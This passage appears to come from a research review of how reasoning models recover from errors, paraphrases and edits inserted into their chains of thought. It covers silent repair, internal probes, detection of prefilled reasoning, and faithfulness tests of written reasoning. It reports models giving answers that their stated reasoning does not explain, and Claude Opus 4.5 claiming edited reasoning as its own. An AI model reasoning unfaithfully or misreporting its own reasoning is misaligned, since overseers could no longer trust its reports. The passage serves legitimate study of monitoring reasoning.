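For several of the models, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more than any other edit, even though a good paraphrase should not lower it at all. At the 10% point, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reached the right answer in 81.3% of continuations after a paraphrase, against 98.8% after a false step. The gaps for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Llama-Nemotron-8B were 14 and 19 percentage points.

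Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the loss of doubt. The paraphrases left out most of the hesitation in the original traces, and only 6.8% of their sentences expressed doubt. The models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences, about half the normal level. Seven of the nine models also wrote 22% to 62% less than before. On this account, the models checked their work less, stopped too soon and made more mistakes.

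Shorter traces cannot fully explain why models lose accuracy after a paraphrase. QwQ-32B wrote 44% less after a paraphrase and EXAONE-Deep-32B wrote 22% less, but both lost almost no accuracy. Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote more than three times as much as before and still became much less accurate.

The comparison with a false step is also uneven, because the paraphrase rewrites everything up to the chosen point, while the other edits change only one step. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of reasoning in several languages, paraphrases had a median similarity to the original text of between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the language, while traces with one added mistake scored at least 0.99. A paraphrase might do more damage simply because it is a much bigger edit.

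Late paraphrases did less harm than early ones, even though they replace more text. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recovered 81.3% of the time after a paraphrase at the 10% point and 96.9% of the time after one at the 90% point. This pattern favours an explanation based on style over one based on the amount of altered text, because after an early paraphrase the model still has nearly all its reasoning to do, in whatever style it has picked up.

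Lost content could explain only part of the drop of 17 or 18 points. GPT-5.1 compared 100 of the mathematics paraphrases with the originals and judged 93 to be equivalent. Even if the other seven had all led to wrong answers, they would have lowered accuracy in this sample by at most seven points.

If a model's behaviour were organised around reaching the correct answer, changing the tone of its reasoning should make little difference. It made almost none for QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B. For the most affected models, a change of tone did more harm than a false statement, which suggests that whether they check their work depends partly on whether the preceding text sounds like it was written by someone who checks.

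### When the trace starts on the wrong problem

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, put unhelpful reasoning at the very beginning of the trace, before the model had written anything. They used four kinds:

- Uninformative text consists of filler such as "let me break this down", with nothing about the problem.
- Irrelevant text comes from a trace that solves a completely different question.
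- Misdirecting text comes from a trace that solves a slightly altered version of the question.
- Incorrect text is a full attempt at the right question, by a weak model, that ends in a wrong answer.

One question, for instance, asks for the value of a fifth-degree polynomial at 8. The misdirecting trace starts by misstating the question, works out the value of a third-degree polynomial at 6, and ends with 1/15 rather than the correct answer, 3/56.

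The main subjects were five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, tested on questions in mathematics, science and programming. Before any text was inserted, the models were shown each question with an unhelpful trace and asked whether the trace would help answer it. The larger models identified irrelevant text almost perfectly. Incorrect solutions were much harder to spot, and models were worse at judging them than at solving the same questions from scratch.

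The model's ability to identify unhelpful text did not carry over when the same text appeared in its own trace. Accuracy, normally above 70%, fell with all four kinds of text. Irrelevant text, incorrect solutions and full-length misdirecting traces reduced accuracy the most, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

Larger models also lost their advantage over smaller ones. When Yang and colleagues inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, the smallest R1-Distill model was right 1.3 times as often as the largest. Larger models did no better, or did worse, in two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. The difference shrank with longer irrelevant passages and disappeared with complete traces because every model did badly on those.

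To see what was going wrong, the researchers read 30 successes and 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model after a short irrelevant passage had disturbed its reasoning. In 16 of the successes, the model detected during the trace that it was working on the wrong question. In nine others, it got back to the right question only in the answer that followed the trace, and the remaining five were lucky guesses. In 28 of the failures, it continued in the manner of the irrelevant passage.

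Yet in 29 of the 30 failures, the model stopped at least once to check its reasoning. It checked details of the irrelevant problem but never checked whether that was the problem it had to solve. So a model can check and correct its reasoning while solving the wrong problem. If we counted only the corrections, these traces would look just as goal-directed as successful ones.

Prompting the models to reconsider did not fully restore their accuracy. An instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect solutions and full-length misdirecting traces, far more than "Wait" did after a single false step. Even so, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy on those two kinds of text.

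### Errors in somebody else's solution

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They gave each model the beginning of a written solution, either original or altered, and asked it to finish. For each type of change, they used 100 problems and compared accuracy between the two versions.

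| Change | Example | Average fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 9 × 4 = 15 | 18.0 |
| Different unit | 14,400 seconds in place of 240 minutes | 8.6 |
| False claim credited to an expert | A remark that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4 | 2.8 |
| Missing steps | The solution jumps to "Therefore, the answer is:" | 2.2 |
| Extra text | Remarks about birth years between correct steps | 0.4 |

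Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, a difference that the averages don't show. After an arithmetic error, Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22%, Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39% and GPT-4o-mini from 98% to 73%. GPT 5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher than they did without the error. With 100 problems, differences of a few points could easily be chance, so the strongest models can't be ranked from these figures.

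Only some of these changes test recovery. The text with different units is still true, and Aravindan and Kejriwal point out that many of the questions do not say which unit the answer should be in. A model that answers in seconds may have lost marks without making a mistake. The false claim follows a correct version of the same sum, so the model can ignore it and carry on. (It did sometimes cause trouble in another way. One model never used the false sum but reinterpreted the whole problem after seeing it, and answered 60 instead of 45.)

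The arithmetic error is a real test, though it may test something closer to proofreading. In one reply, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that "the partial solution" had a typo, as one might say of another person's work. A model that treats the text as someone else's may be more willing to correct it than if the same error appeared in its own trace.

### Why the results disagree

The source of the text a model continues seems to matter less than one might expect. QwQ-32B lost only about two points when it continued a trace by a much weaker model. Yang and colleagues took the irrelevant passages they inserted from traces by R1-Distill models, so an unfamiliar style cannot explain why R1-Distill models followed them.

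The amount of correct reasoning around the error probably matters more. A false step in the model's own trace comes after correct steps that may contradict it, and usually after a restatement of the question. A trace that begins with a complete wrong solution has neither. The wrong solution also ends with a final answer, which the model can repeat without making another mistake. To recover, the model would have to reconsider a problem that its own trace presents as solved.

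The position of an edit matters for a similar reason. At the 10% point in the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, the model had already begun its own solution, whereas Yang and colleagues inserted their unhelpful text before the model had started. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) also found that earlier errors did more harm. Jia and Mu changed one step in a correct solution that the model had written itself, removed the steps after it and let the model continue. The model then reached a wrong answer in 33.5% of continuations when the change came a quarter of the way through, 27.4% when it came halfway and 22.5% when it came three-quarters of the way through. Part of the difference came from the number of steps left. With one or two steps left, 19.7% of continuations went wrong, compared with 41.0% with nine or more.

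The difficulty of the problem had a much larger effect in the same experiments. Gemma-2-9B-IT, an ordinary chat model from Google, normally solves 86.5% of GSM8K problems, and only 3.9% of its continuations went wrong after a changed step. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, its normal accuracy was 74.8% and 22.3% of continuations went wrong. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the figures were 57.9% and 40.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 12.4% of continuations went wrong on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard.

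The false steps on GSM8K were wrong numbers or operations, while those on the other two sets were misleading statements in words, so Jia and Mu also compared false steps of the same kind across tasks. Changes to numbers led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. The size of the numerical error made almost no difference. The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. People checked a random sample by hand and found a rate of 24%, still higher than the 15% for MMLU.

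Von Recum and colleagues found high recovery rates, but they kept only problems that all nine models, including the weakest, had solved. These problems are easy for QwQ-32B and the other strong models, and Jia and Mu found the fewest failures on problems that were easy for the model. The high rates show that strong models recover on problems well within their ability, but these models might recover much less often on problems near the limit of what they can do.

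Two of the studies that inserted errors tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K problems. When Jia and Mu changed a step in the model's own solutions, 12.4% of its continuations went wrong. When Aravindan and Kejriwal put an arithmetic error into a solution they supplied, its accuracy fell by 35 points. Much of the gap may be because Jia and Mu tested the model only on problems it had already solved, about 55% of the set. The experiments also differed in whose solution the model continued and how the researchers presented it, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

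Training may also matter. Jia and Mu found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, went wrong in only 2.7% of continuations on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, well below the rates for the two chat models. But they changed the worked solution that this model writes after its reasoning trace, so the result shows that it resists errors in that solution, not necessarily that it recovers from errors in the trace.

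### Real mistakes and newer models

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the errors. A model's own mistakes are harder to study, because nobody chooses where they occur, and they may also be harder to recover from. If a model went wrong because it misunderstood something, it may well make the same mistake when it rechecks its reasoning.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes a test on traces in which Qwen3-4B failed to solve problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The experimenters cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points and drew 16 continuations from each. In the traces they show, many continuations from early cuts reached the right answer, but the success rate dropped sharply after a certain point and stayed low. Later cuts kept more of the faulty reasoning, whereas errors planted later in a trace usually did less harm because more of the correct solution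 was already in place.

Recovery from a model's own mistakes also depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined traces with at least one detectable failure and found that the share reaching the right answer differed sharply between benchmarks. Among those traces, the ones in which the model corrected itself were right more often, by 39 percentage points. This correlation doesn't show that self-correction caused the difference, because mistakes that are easier to notice may also be easier to fix.

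Most research from the second half of 2026 uses small or older models, so it does not yet show how the strongest current models would do. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), for example, four open-weight chat models solved fewer than 40% of problems even after the experimenters showed them where the error was. The results for GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest stronger models do far better on simple arithmetic, but those problems are easy for them. A fair comparison would give each model problems it solves only some of the time.

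## Do models notice an inserted error, or get past it without saying so?

Models do both, in proportions that vary widely between models. In 2024, GPT-4 usually repaired an inserted error in its written reasoning, while Claude 3 Opus usually reached the right answer with no visible repair. Internal measurements of newer models suggest that some carry information about errors that never appears in the text. It is much harder to show that this information causes them to return to the right answer.

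### Large errors, small errors and garbled letters

Yee and colleagues took correct solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had written for arithmetic word problems, changed a number in each, and had each model continue its own solutions from there. They started with 300 solutions per model from each of four problem sets. Three students sorted the recoveries by hand because the researchers could not build an accurate automatic method.

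The recoveries classed as "faithful" include corrections made without comment, so "visible repair" describes them better. In the other recoveries, models reached the right answer with no sign of a repair, or after some incoherent text.

The first experiment varied how noticeable the error was, by adding either 1 or 101 to the same number. The second varied how much reason the model had to expect an error. In one version, the researchers replaced ten non-numerical characters earlier in the solution with random ones. In another, they added the warning "being careful to notice and fix any mistakes" to the prompt. The planted error in this second experiment changed a number by at most 3.

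The table gives the results on GSM8K. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of continuations that recovered with a visible repair, and the second is the percentage that recovered without one.

| Condition | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 1 | 50.7 / 28.4 | 2.7 / 65.0 | 2.6 / 29.2 |
| Error of 101 | 81.1 / 16.7 | 1.8 / 87.9 | 7.0 / 72.3 |
| Error of up to 3 | 51.8 / 26.8 | 3.2 / 66.4 | 1.1 / 41.1 |
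| Error of up to 3, garbled letters | 69.2 / 14.3 | 1.4 / 97.3 | 0.8 / 51.5 |
| Error of up to 3, warning | 65.2 / 14.7 | 15.9 / 60.9 | 4.2 / 38.4 |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error. GPT-4's additional recoveries came with a visible repair, but almost none of the other two models' did. On the other three problem sets, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus followed the same pattern, but about a quarter to just over half of Llama 3's additional recoveries came with a visible repair.

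The garbled letters raised Claude 3 Opus's total recovery from 70% to 99%, almost all of it silent, even though they gave no hint of where the error was. Perhaps the model relied less on text that looked corrupted and worked from the question instead, but the experiment can't confirm this. The warning mostly changed how openly the models recovered. It multiplied Claude's visible repairs by five but raised its total recovery by only seven percentage points.

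The third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied how much the surrounding text supported the right value. A copying error changes a number that already appears correctly in the question or the earlier reasoning, so the model can look it up. A calculation error changes a newly computed value, so the model has to work it out again. A propagated error changes a newly computed value and its next appearance, so the trace seems to support the mistake.

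| Error | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 58.1 / 36.9 | 67.6 / 30.2 |
| Calculation | 51.8 / 26.8 | 55.1 / 21.4 |
| Propagated calculation | 12.8 / 13.6 | 13.6 / 40.9 |

Visible repairs became rare once the error had spread. Silent recoveries also fell on GSM8K but nearly doubled on SVAMP, and Yee and colleagues do not explain the difference.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 corrected an inserted error without saying so but kept a wrong number that depended on it. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The altered solution gives Samantha $123 and therefore Daisy $173. When GPT-4 added up the total, it used the correct $125 for Samantha but kept $173 for Daisy, and got $398 instead of $400.

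### Does a dissociation mean two mechanisms?

Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. They borrow the argument from neuropsychology, where researchers look for dissociations. If one injury impairs a patient's speech but not their understanding, and another does the reverse, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain. Similarly, if a larger error makes GPT-4 recover openly more often and silently less often, a single process that became stronger would not explain both changes.

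But a single repair process could explain them if the model's tendency to show its repairs also changed. Suppose that a model repairs an error with probability r, and that a share c of its repairs are visible in the text. Then

visible recovery = r × c

silent recovery = r × (1 − c).

(This is an illustration and not part of the study.) For GPT-4 on GSM8K, increasing the inserted error from 1 to 101 raises the recovery rate, r, from 0.79 to 0.98, and the share of recoveries in which the model shows the repair, c, from 0.64 to 0.83. Silent recovery falls from 0.28 to 0.17 even though the model repairs more errors. For Llama 3, r rises from 0.32 to 0.79, while c barely changes, from 0.08 to 0.09. The dissociation shows that repairing an error and showing the repair can vary separately, but it doesn't show that a model has two ways of repairing.

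Another problem is that the direction of the effect varies between models. Yee and colleagues write that factors which raised one kind of recovery lowered the other, but the larger error raised both in Llama 3. In Claude 3 Opus, it raised silent recovery and slightly lowered visible repair, the opposite of its effect in GPT-4. A dissociation within one model can still be real if another model shows the reverse. But if two mechanisms exist, we can't say in general what triggers each one, and the mechanisms themselves may differ between models. Differences in how companies train their models to comment on their own work would produce the same pattern.

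The result for GPT-4 also depends partly on how the researchers classified incoherent text. On GSM8K, recoveries that followed incoherent text fell from 22.3% to 10.1% with the larger error, and recoveries with no trace of a repair hardly changed (6.1% and 6.6%). Yee and colleagues repeated their analysis counting only the latter as silent. The dissociation held for the size and position of the error, but for GPT-4 it was no longer statistically significant with garbled letters. (With a warning, it had not been significant even in the main analysis.)

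### Hidden self-correction

Newer models also recover both explicitly and silently, and *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found both kinds of recovery in models without special training for reasoning. The most detailed evidence on silent recovery comes from Phan and colleagues, who studied three R1-Distill models and Qwen3-4B. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the start of a trace and stopped right after an arithmetic mistake, and the model under test continued from there.

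In 55% to 78% of runs on GSM8K, the R1-Distill models ended the trace with a wrong conclusion but then gave the right answer. Their traces reached the right conclusion in fewer than 6% of runs. Qwen3-4B was more like GPT-4, since its trace recovered in 42.7% of runs, and in another 20.1% only its final answer recovered.

In runs without a planted error, the model wrote a wrong trace but still gave the right answer at most 1.9% of the time, partly because wrong traces were rare. Among the wrong traces on GSM8K, about 5% to 11% led to a right answer, still far below the rate for planted errors. We would expect this gap if the models' own errors came mostly on problems they can't solve, since GPT-5 planted errors in every problem, including easy ones.

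Phan and colleagues believe that the models detected the mistake without saying so. A model could also get the right answer by solving the problem again after the trace ended, without detecting the mistake. To test this, they hid the question before the model gave its final answer, so that it could see only the faulty trace. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still recovered in 66.8% of GSM8K runs, compared with 74.0% when it could see the question.

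Even with the question hidden, the model may still have been able to work out the problem from the trace. In the printed example, a woman eats three of her ducks' 16 eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The faulty trace contains all of these numbers, so the model could use them to solve the problem again. It must have replaced the false sum 3 + 4 = 6 with the correct one, but recalculating would do this whether or not the model compared the two results.

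The researchers therefore looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, and it distinguished runs that recovered from runs that did not well, even though every run contained a planted error. But they took the activations from the final answer, where a run that recovered is already writing correct calculations, so the probe may have detected the correction rather than whatever caused it.

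Changing the activations gave stronger evidence. Phan and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between runs that recovered silently and ordinary correct runs, which they call the critique vector. Adding this vector to Qwen3-4B's activations as it wrote raised its accuracy after a planted error on GSM8K from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Something along this direction therefore influences recovery.

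The vector may reflect a general inclination to double-check rather than a response to a particular mistake. The words most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "Actually". Adding the vector also made Qwen3-4B somewhat more likely to find fault with correct solutions, an effect expected from a general increase in suspicion but not from a detector for one specific error.

### What a model's stated confidence leaves out

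Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied mistakes that models made on their own. They trained a probe on activations from the end of each trace to predict whether its answer was wrong. They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong trace than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

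For Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model, the probe reached 0.95 on 200 new problems, while the model's own stated confidence reached only 0.67. That confidence averaged 4.87 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones on a scale of 1 to 5. Most of what the activations could have revealed was therefore missing from the text. The probe's score was highest for this model and ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 for the other four models with results on new problems.

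It is less clear whether this amounts to awareness of an error. A probe on the first reasoning step alone reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues report that no error had yet appeared in the text at that step. A signal that precedes the error can't be a response to it, but might reflect how hard the problem is for the model, or a bad plan.

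To rule out problem difficulty as the explanation, the researchers compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones, so the probe captured more than difficulty. The gap almost vanished for Qwen2.5-14B. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the one reasoning model they tested, right attempts had the higher average score, but they had only 14 suitable problems, so the difference could easily be chance.

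Attempts to use the signal to correct mistakes mostly failed:

- Removing the "error" direction from the activations changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- Choosing the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12 gave Qwen2.5-3B an accuracy of 62%, against 75% for taking the most common answer.
- Asking the model to revise answers lowered accuracy by three points, and asking only when the answer really was wrong raised it by one.
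- Mixing in activations from a correct attempt in equal parts reduced the same model's accuracy from 65% to 0%, because its output became incoherent.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal can reveal an error but not correct it. The last test only weakly supports this, since such a crude intervention could break a process that the signal does control. In a gentler version on problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved only sometimes, subtracting the error direction raised its accuracy from 33% to 47%, but none of these results shows that the signal helps a model recover.

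A related experiment suggests that models can often act on doubt but seldom express it when they make a mistake. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four chat models state their confidence after every step of a mathematics problem. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistake in each attempt, choosing the same step as a person in 28 of 30 attempts checked by hand. At the first mistake, average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more in 8.7% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and in fewer than 2% for the other three models.

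Theron then rewrote the stated confidence at the mistaken step and let the model continue. The models corrected themselves 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often when the text gave 10% confidence instead of 95%. The gains may be larger than those of Yuan and colleagues because the doubt appeared exactly where the mistake was, on problems that the model solved some of the time. But doubt after a correct step lowered the rate of right answers by up to 22.8 points.

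Theron's results fit the idea that these models are better at repairing mistakes than at finding them. They also make the word "Wait" weaker evidence of noticing, since a model can respond to doubt that someone else has placed in its text. (Expressions of doubt after an edit are also nearly as common in traces that fail as in those that succeed.)

### Noticing a mistake and noticing an edit

A model can detect that a step is wrong without detecting that someone changed it. Flint's square-root program, for instance, corrects an overwritten estimate, but it keeps no record of its previous estimate, so it cannot distinguish an overwritten value from one it computed.

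Napa and colleagues tested whether four large open-weight reasoning models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking) can detect edits to their reasoning traces. The questions covered science, mathematics and other academic subjects. The researchers edited half of the traces and told the models that someone might have changed their reasoning. Across the experiments they made six kinds of edit: inserting an irrelevant sentence, deleting one step, deleting the second half of the trace, paraphrasing one step, paraphrasing the whole text, and substituting another model's trace.

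Even with the warning, the models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling edited traces from unedited ones, and the difference was often not statistically significant. This was true for most results on science and general academic questions, even when half the trace was missing. The models did no better when they had to watch for edits while still reasoning.

The models also had no clear advantage with their own traces. When Napa and colleagues repeated the test with other models' traces, accuracy on the general academic questions was about the same. The models seem to have looked for anything odd in the reasoning, without recognising their own way of thinking.

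In a separate test, the researchers told the models what kind of edit they had made and asked where it was. On the general academic questions, the models located an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. For a deleted or paraphrased step, the rate was in the low single digits. Deletions may be hard to locate because the deleted text is no longer there to identify. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that, of the flaws in a chain of reasoning, omissions were the hardest for both people and models to detect.

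In the few successes, models relied on various clues. Kimi K2.5 found one deletion because the options in the trace ran from A to G and then skipped to I. It identified a paraphrase because one sentence was more formal than its neighbours. When the inserted sentence was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the reasoning, models scored well below 50% at detecting it in unfinished traces, which is odd because always answering "no" would score 50%.

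In these results, a model can lose half its reasoning, or be given reasoning it did not write, and barely notice. This does not show that the models would miss a false step, because none of the six edits was designed to introduce one.

Some of the strongest closed models do better. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbusters, then prefilled reasoning that favoured the option the model normally rejected. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified about 35% of these edits and never flagged an unedited trace. With more explicit instructions, it caught 95%. But outsiders can't edit Claude's hidden trace, so the researchers put the reasoning in a visible block in the reply, which may have been easier to recognise as foreign.

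Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model went back to its usual preference, which they call resistance. Across models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. In a quarter of trials with edited reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice but said the text was its own. In another 11%, it identified the edit but followed it. A change of writing style mainly affected detection, while a clash with the model's preferences mainly affected resistance.

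When nobody asked, models almost never remarked on an edit. In a test on ordinary conversations with one turn replaced, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did so unprompted. (An earlier informal study that Napa and colleagues cite found that models were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions.)

### Two mechanisms, tested from the inside

A model may also detect that text is not its own without being able to report it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain chat models were about the next token. Each of five models was more certain when continuing its own text than when continuing another model's, even when both models had answered the same question. The effect was absent in the smallest models and grew with model size.

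They then asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. To find out what the verdict depended on, they waited until the model had finished its answer and then altered its stored activations for the question. When the question had asked only for "a food" and they prefilled an answer about haggis, the model normally reported the prefill. It no longer did so when they replaced the stored activations with those from a question about haggis. The model was apparently comparing its answer with a record of what it was going to write about.

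This comparison did not use the internal signals that G. and Lindsey linked to the model's uncertainty. When they applied only the part of the change that affected those signals, the verdict stayed the same, but the rest of the change was enough to reverse it. This is much stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than a difference in rates, because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly. A similar test could answer the question Yee and colleagues raised about explicit and silent recovery, but only in a model whose internals researchers can inspect.

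*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result with Claude models. When the experimenters prefilled an out-of-place word, the model usually called it an accident. But when they had also added the corresponding concept to the model's earlier activations, it claimed the word was intentional.

### Does a system have to notice in order to pursue a goal?

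People can pursue a goal without noticing all their mistakes. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* analysed 14,841 typing errors and found that typists reported only about two-thirds of them, although they were trying to type the right word.

People are also poor at noticing edits. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* describes experiments by Logan and Crump in which typists took the blame for errors that the experimenter inserted on the screen, and overlooked their own errors when the experimenter corrected them. They judged their accuracy by the screen, yet their fingers slowed down only after errors they had actually typed. A language model's failure to detect an edit is therefore no evidence that it lacks a goal.

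A system that stays on course by feedback, like the torpedo, has to detect how far off it is, but it doesn't have to record why. Explicit recovery is useful evidence because it shows the model rejecting the false step before it returns to 64. When recovery is silent, we can't tell whether the model corrected the step or never used it.

An internal signal could fill that gap if it appeared after a false step but not after a true one, and if suppressing it made the model follow the error. The critique vector meets something like the second condition. Nobody has shown that it meets the first, because Phan and colleagues compared faulty traces with ordinary ones rather than with traces containing a true step written by GPT-5. The signal that Yuan and colleagues found meets neither condition, since it appears before the mistake and altering it had little effect.

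Noticing an edit would provide a different kind of evidence. If a model disowns a passage because it conflicts with what it was about to write, it has kept some record of its intention, which a thermostat-like account of goals would require. But intending to write about haggis is very different from having the goal of solving a problem, and a model could also detect an edit from style alone.

A recovery test can be weaker if the model detects signs that somebody else wrote the inserted step, because it might then discard the step whether it is true or false. Experimenters can check for this by inserting a true step from the same outside source. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, a false step generally lengthened traces more than a correct step by another model did. This suggests that the models reacted to the falsehood and not only to the change of author, although a correct step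 also saves the model some work, which could explain part of the difference.

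## Does recovery show that the written reasoning is unfaithful?

Recovery alone does not show that the written reasoning is unfaithful. When a model gives the right answer despite an inserted mistake, the mistaken step did not determine the answer, but a correction the model wrote afterwards may have. The practice of treating recovery as evidence of unfaithfulness goes back to tests that Lanham and colleagues published in 2023, on a model that wrote about four sentences before answering. It suits those short traces better than the long ones in which reasoning models correct themselves.

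### The four tests of 2023

Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether people could treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answers. Most of their experiments used a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight sets, ranging from school science to algebra and logic, and wrote 100 traces for each question. The researchers then interfered with the traces in four ways:

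- Early answering cuts the trace after each sentence in turn, starting with no sentences at all, and asks for the answer at once.
- Adding mistakes replaces one sentence with a false version by another model, and the original model continues from there.
- Paraphrasing rewords the opening of the trace, in case the model had hidden information in its choice of words.
- Filler tokens replace the whole trace with rows of dots, in case a trace helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers.

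Rewording the trace barely changed accuracy, and replacing it with dots gave no improvement over having no trace. The main remaining concern was post-hoc reasoning, which the early-answering and adding-mistakes tests are designed to detect.

For those two tests, the researchers plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the trace came before the cut or the mistake. The score is the area over that curve (AOC), and a higher score means that the answer depends more on the trace. If the answer never changes, the curve stays at 100% and the AOC is 0. Suppose a model gives its original answer 40% of the time with no trace, 50% with a quarter of it, 60% with half, 80% with three-quarters and always with all of it. The average height of the curve is then 0.65, so the AOC is 0.35.

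| Question set | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
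| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On AQuA, the algebra set, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, while on the three school science sets it did so less than 10% of the time. How much the model depended on the trace had little to do with how much the trace improved its accuracy. On LogiQA, the trace raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet LogiQA had the second-highest AOC.

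Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes with a measure that takes less compute, which is how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, and on six of them it also changed its answer more often than the smaller models did. They repeated the comparison on addition problems, where they could control the difficulty by changing how many numbers were added. Larger models gave the same answer with and without a trace more often, and so did any given model on easier sums. They concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

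### What does an unchanged answer prove?

The argument from an inserted mistake has three steps:

1. If the trace determined the answer, a mistake in the trace would change the answer.
2. The answer did not change.
3. So the trace probably did not determine the answer.

The logic is fine, but the first premise holds only if nothing after the mistake can undo it. In this test, the model writes the rest of the trace itself, so it can correct the mistake. Suppose the puzzle involves writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number, and the false step is 500 + N = 9N + 12. If the model goes on to write "Wait, it should be 9N − 12, so 8N = 512" and answers 64, it may have read the mistake, corrected it in writing and used the correction to get 64. Under the AOC, this run still counts as evidence that the model ignores its reasoning.

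This loophole probably had little effect on the original results. Early answering leaves no room for a repair, and it ranked the eight sets in almost the same order. Inserted mistakes also changed the answer more than cuts did on every set, but they should have changed it less if the model routinely repaired them. This comparison is a bit rough because the model also rewrites the rest of the trace in the mistakes test, which alone will change some answers. The loophole is a bigger concern for reasoning models, which often write "Wait, no" within a few sentences of an edit.

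Lanham and colleagues also interpreted their tests more carefully than some later researchers have. They write that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that unfaithful reasoning need not be post-hoc. They designed each test to rule out one way a trace could mislead. They had no independent access to what the model was computing, so none of the tests could confirm that a trace was faithful.

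Two years later, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) scored the same outcome the opposite way in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. They gave six open-weight reasoning models traces containing a false restatement of the answer options, such as one that moved every option down a letter. They counted a run as faithful if the model explicitly rejected the false step and kept its original conclusion, or if it accepted the step and changed its conclusion to match. They counted a run as unfaithful if the model accepted the step but kept its original conclusion, or if it rejected the step but changed its conclusion anyway.

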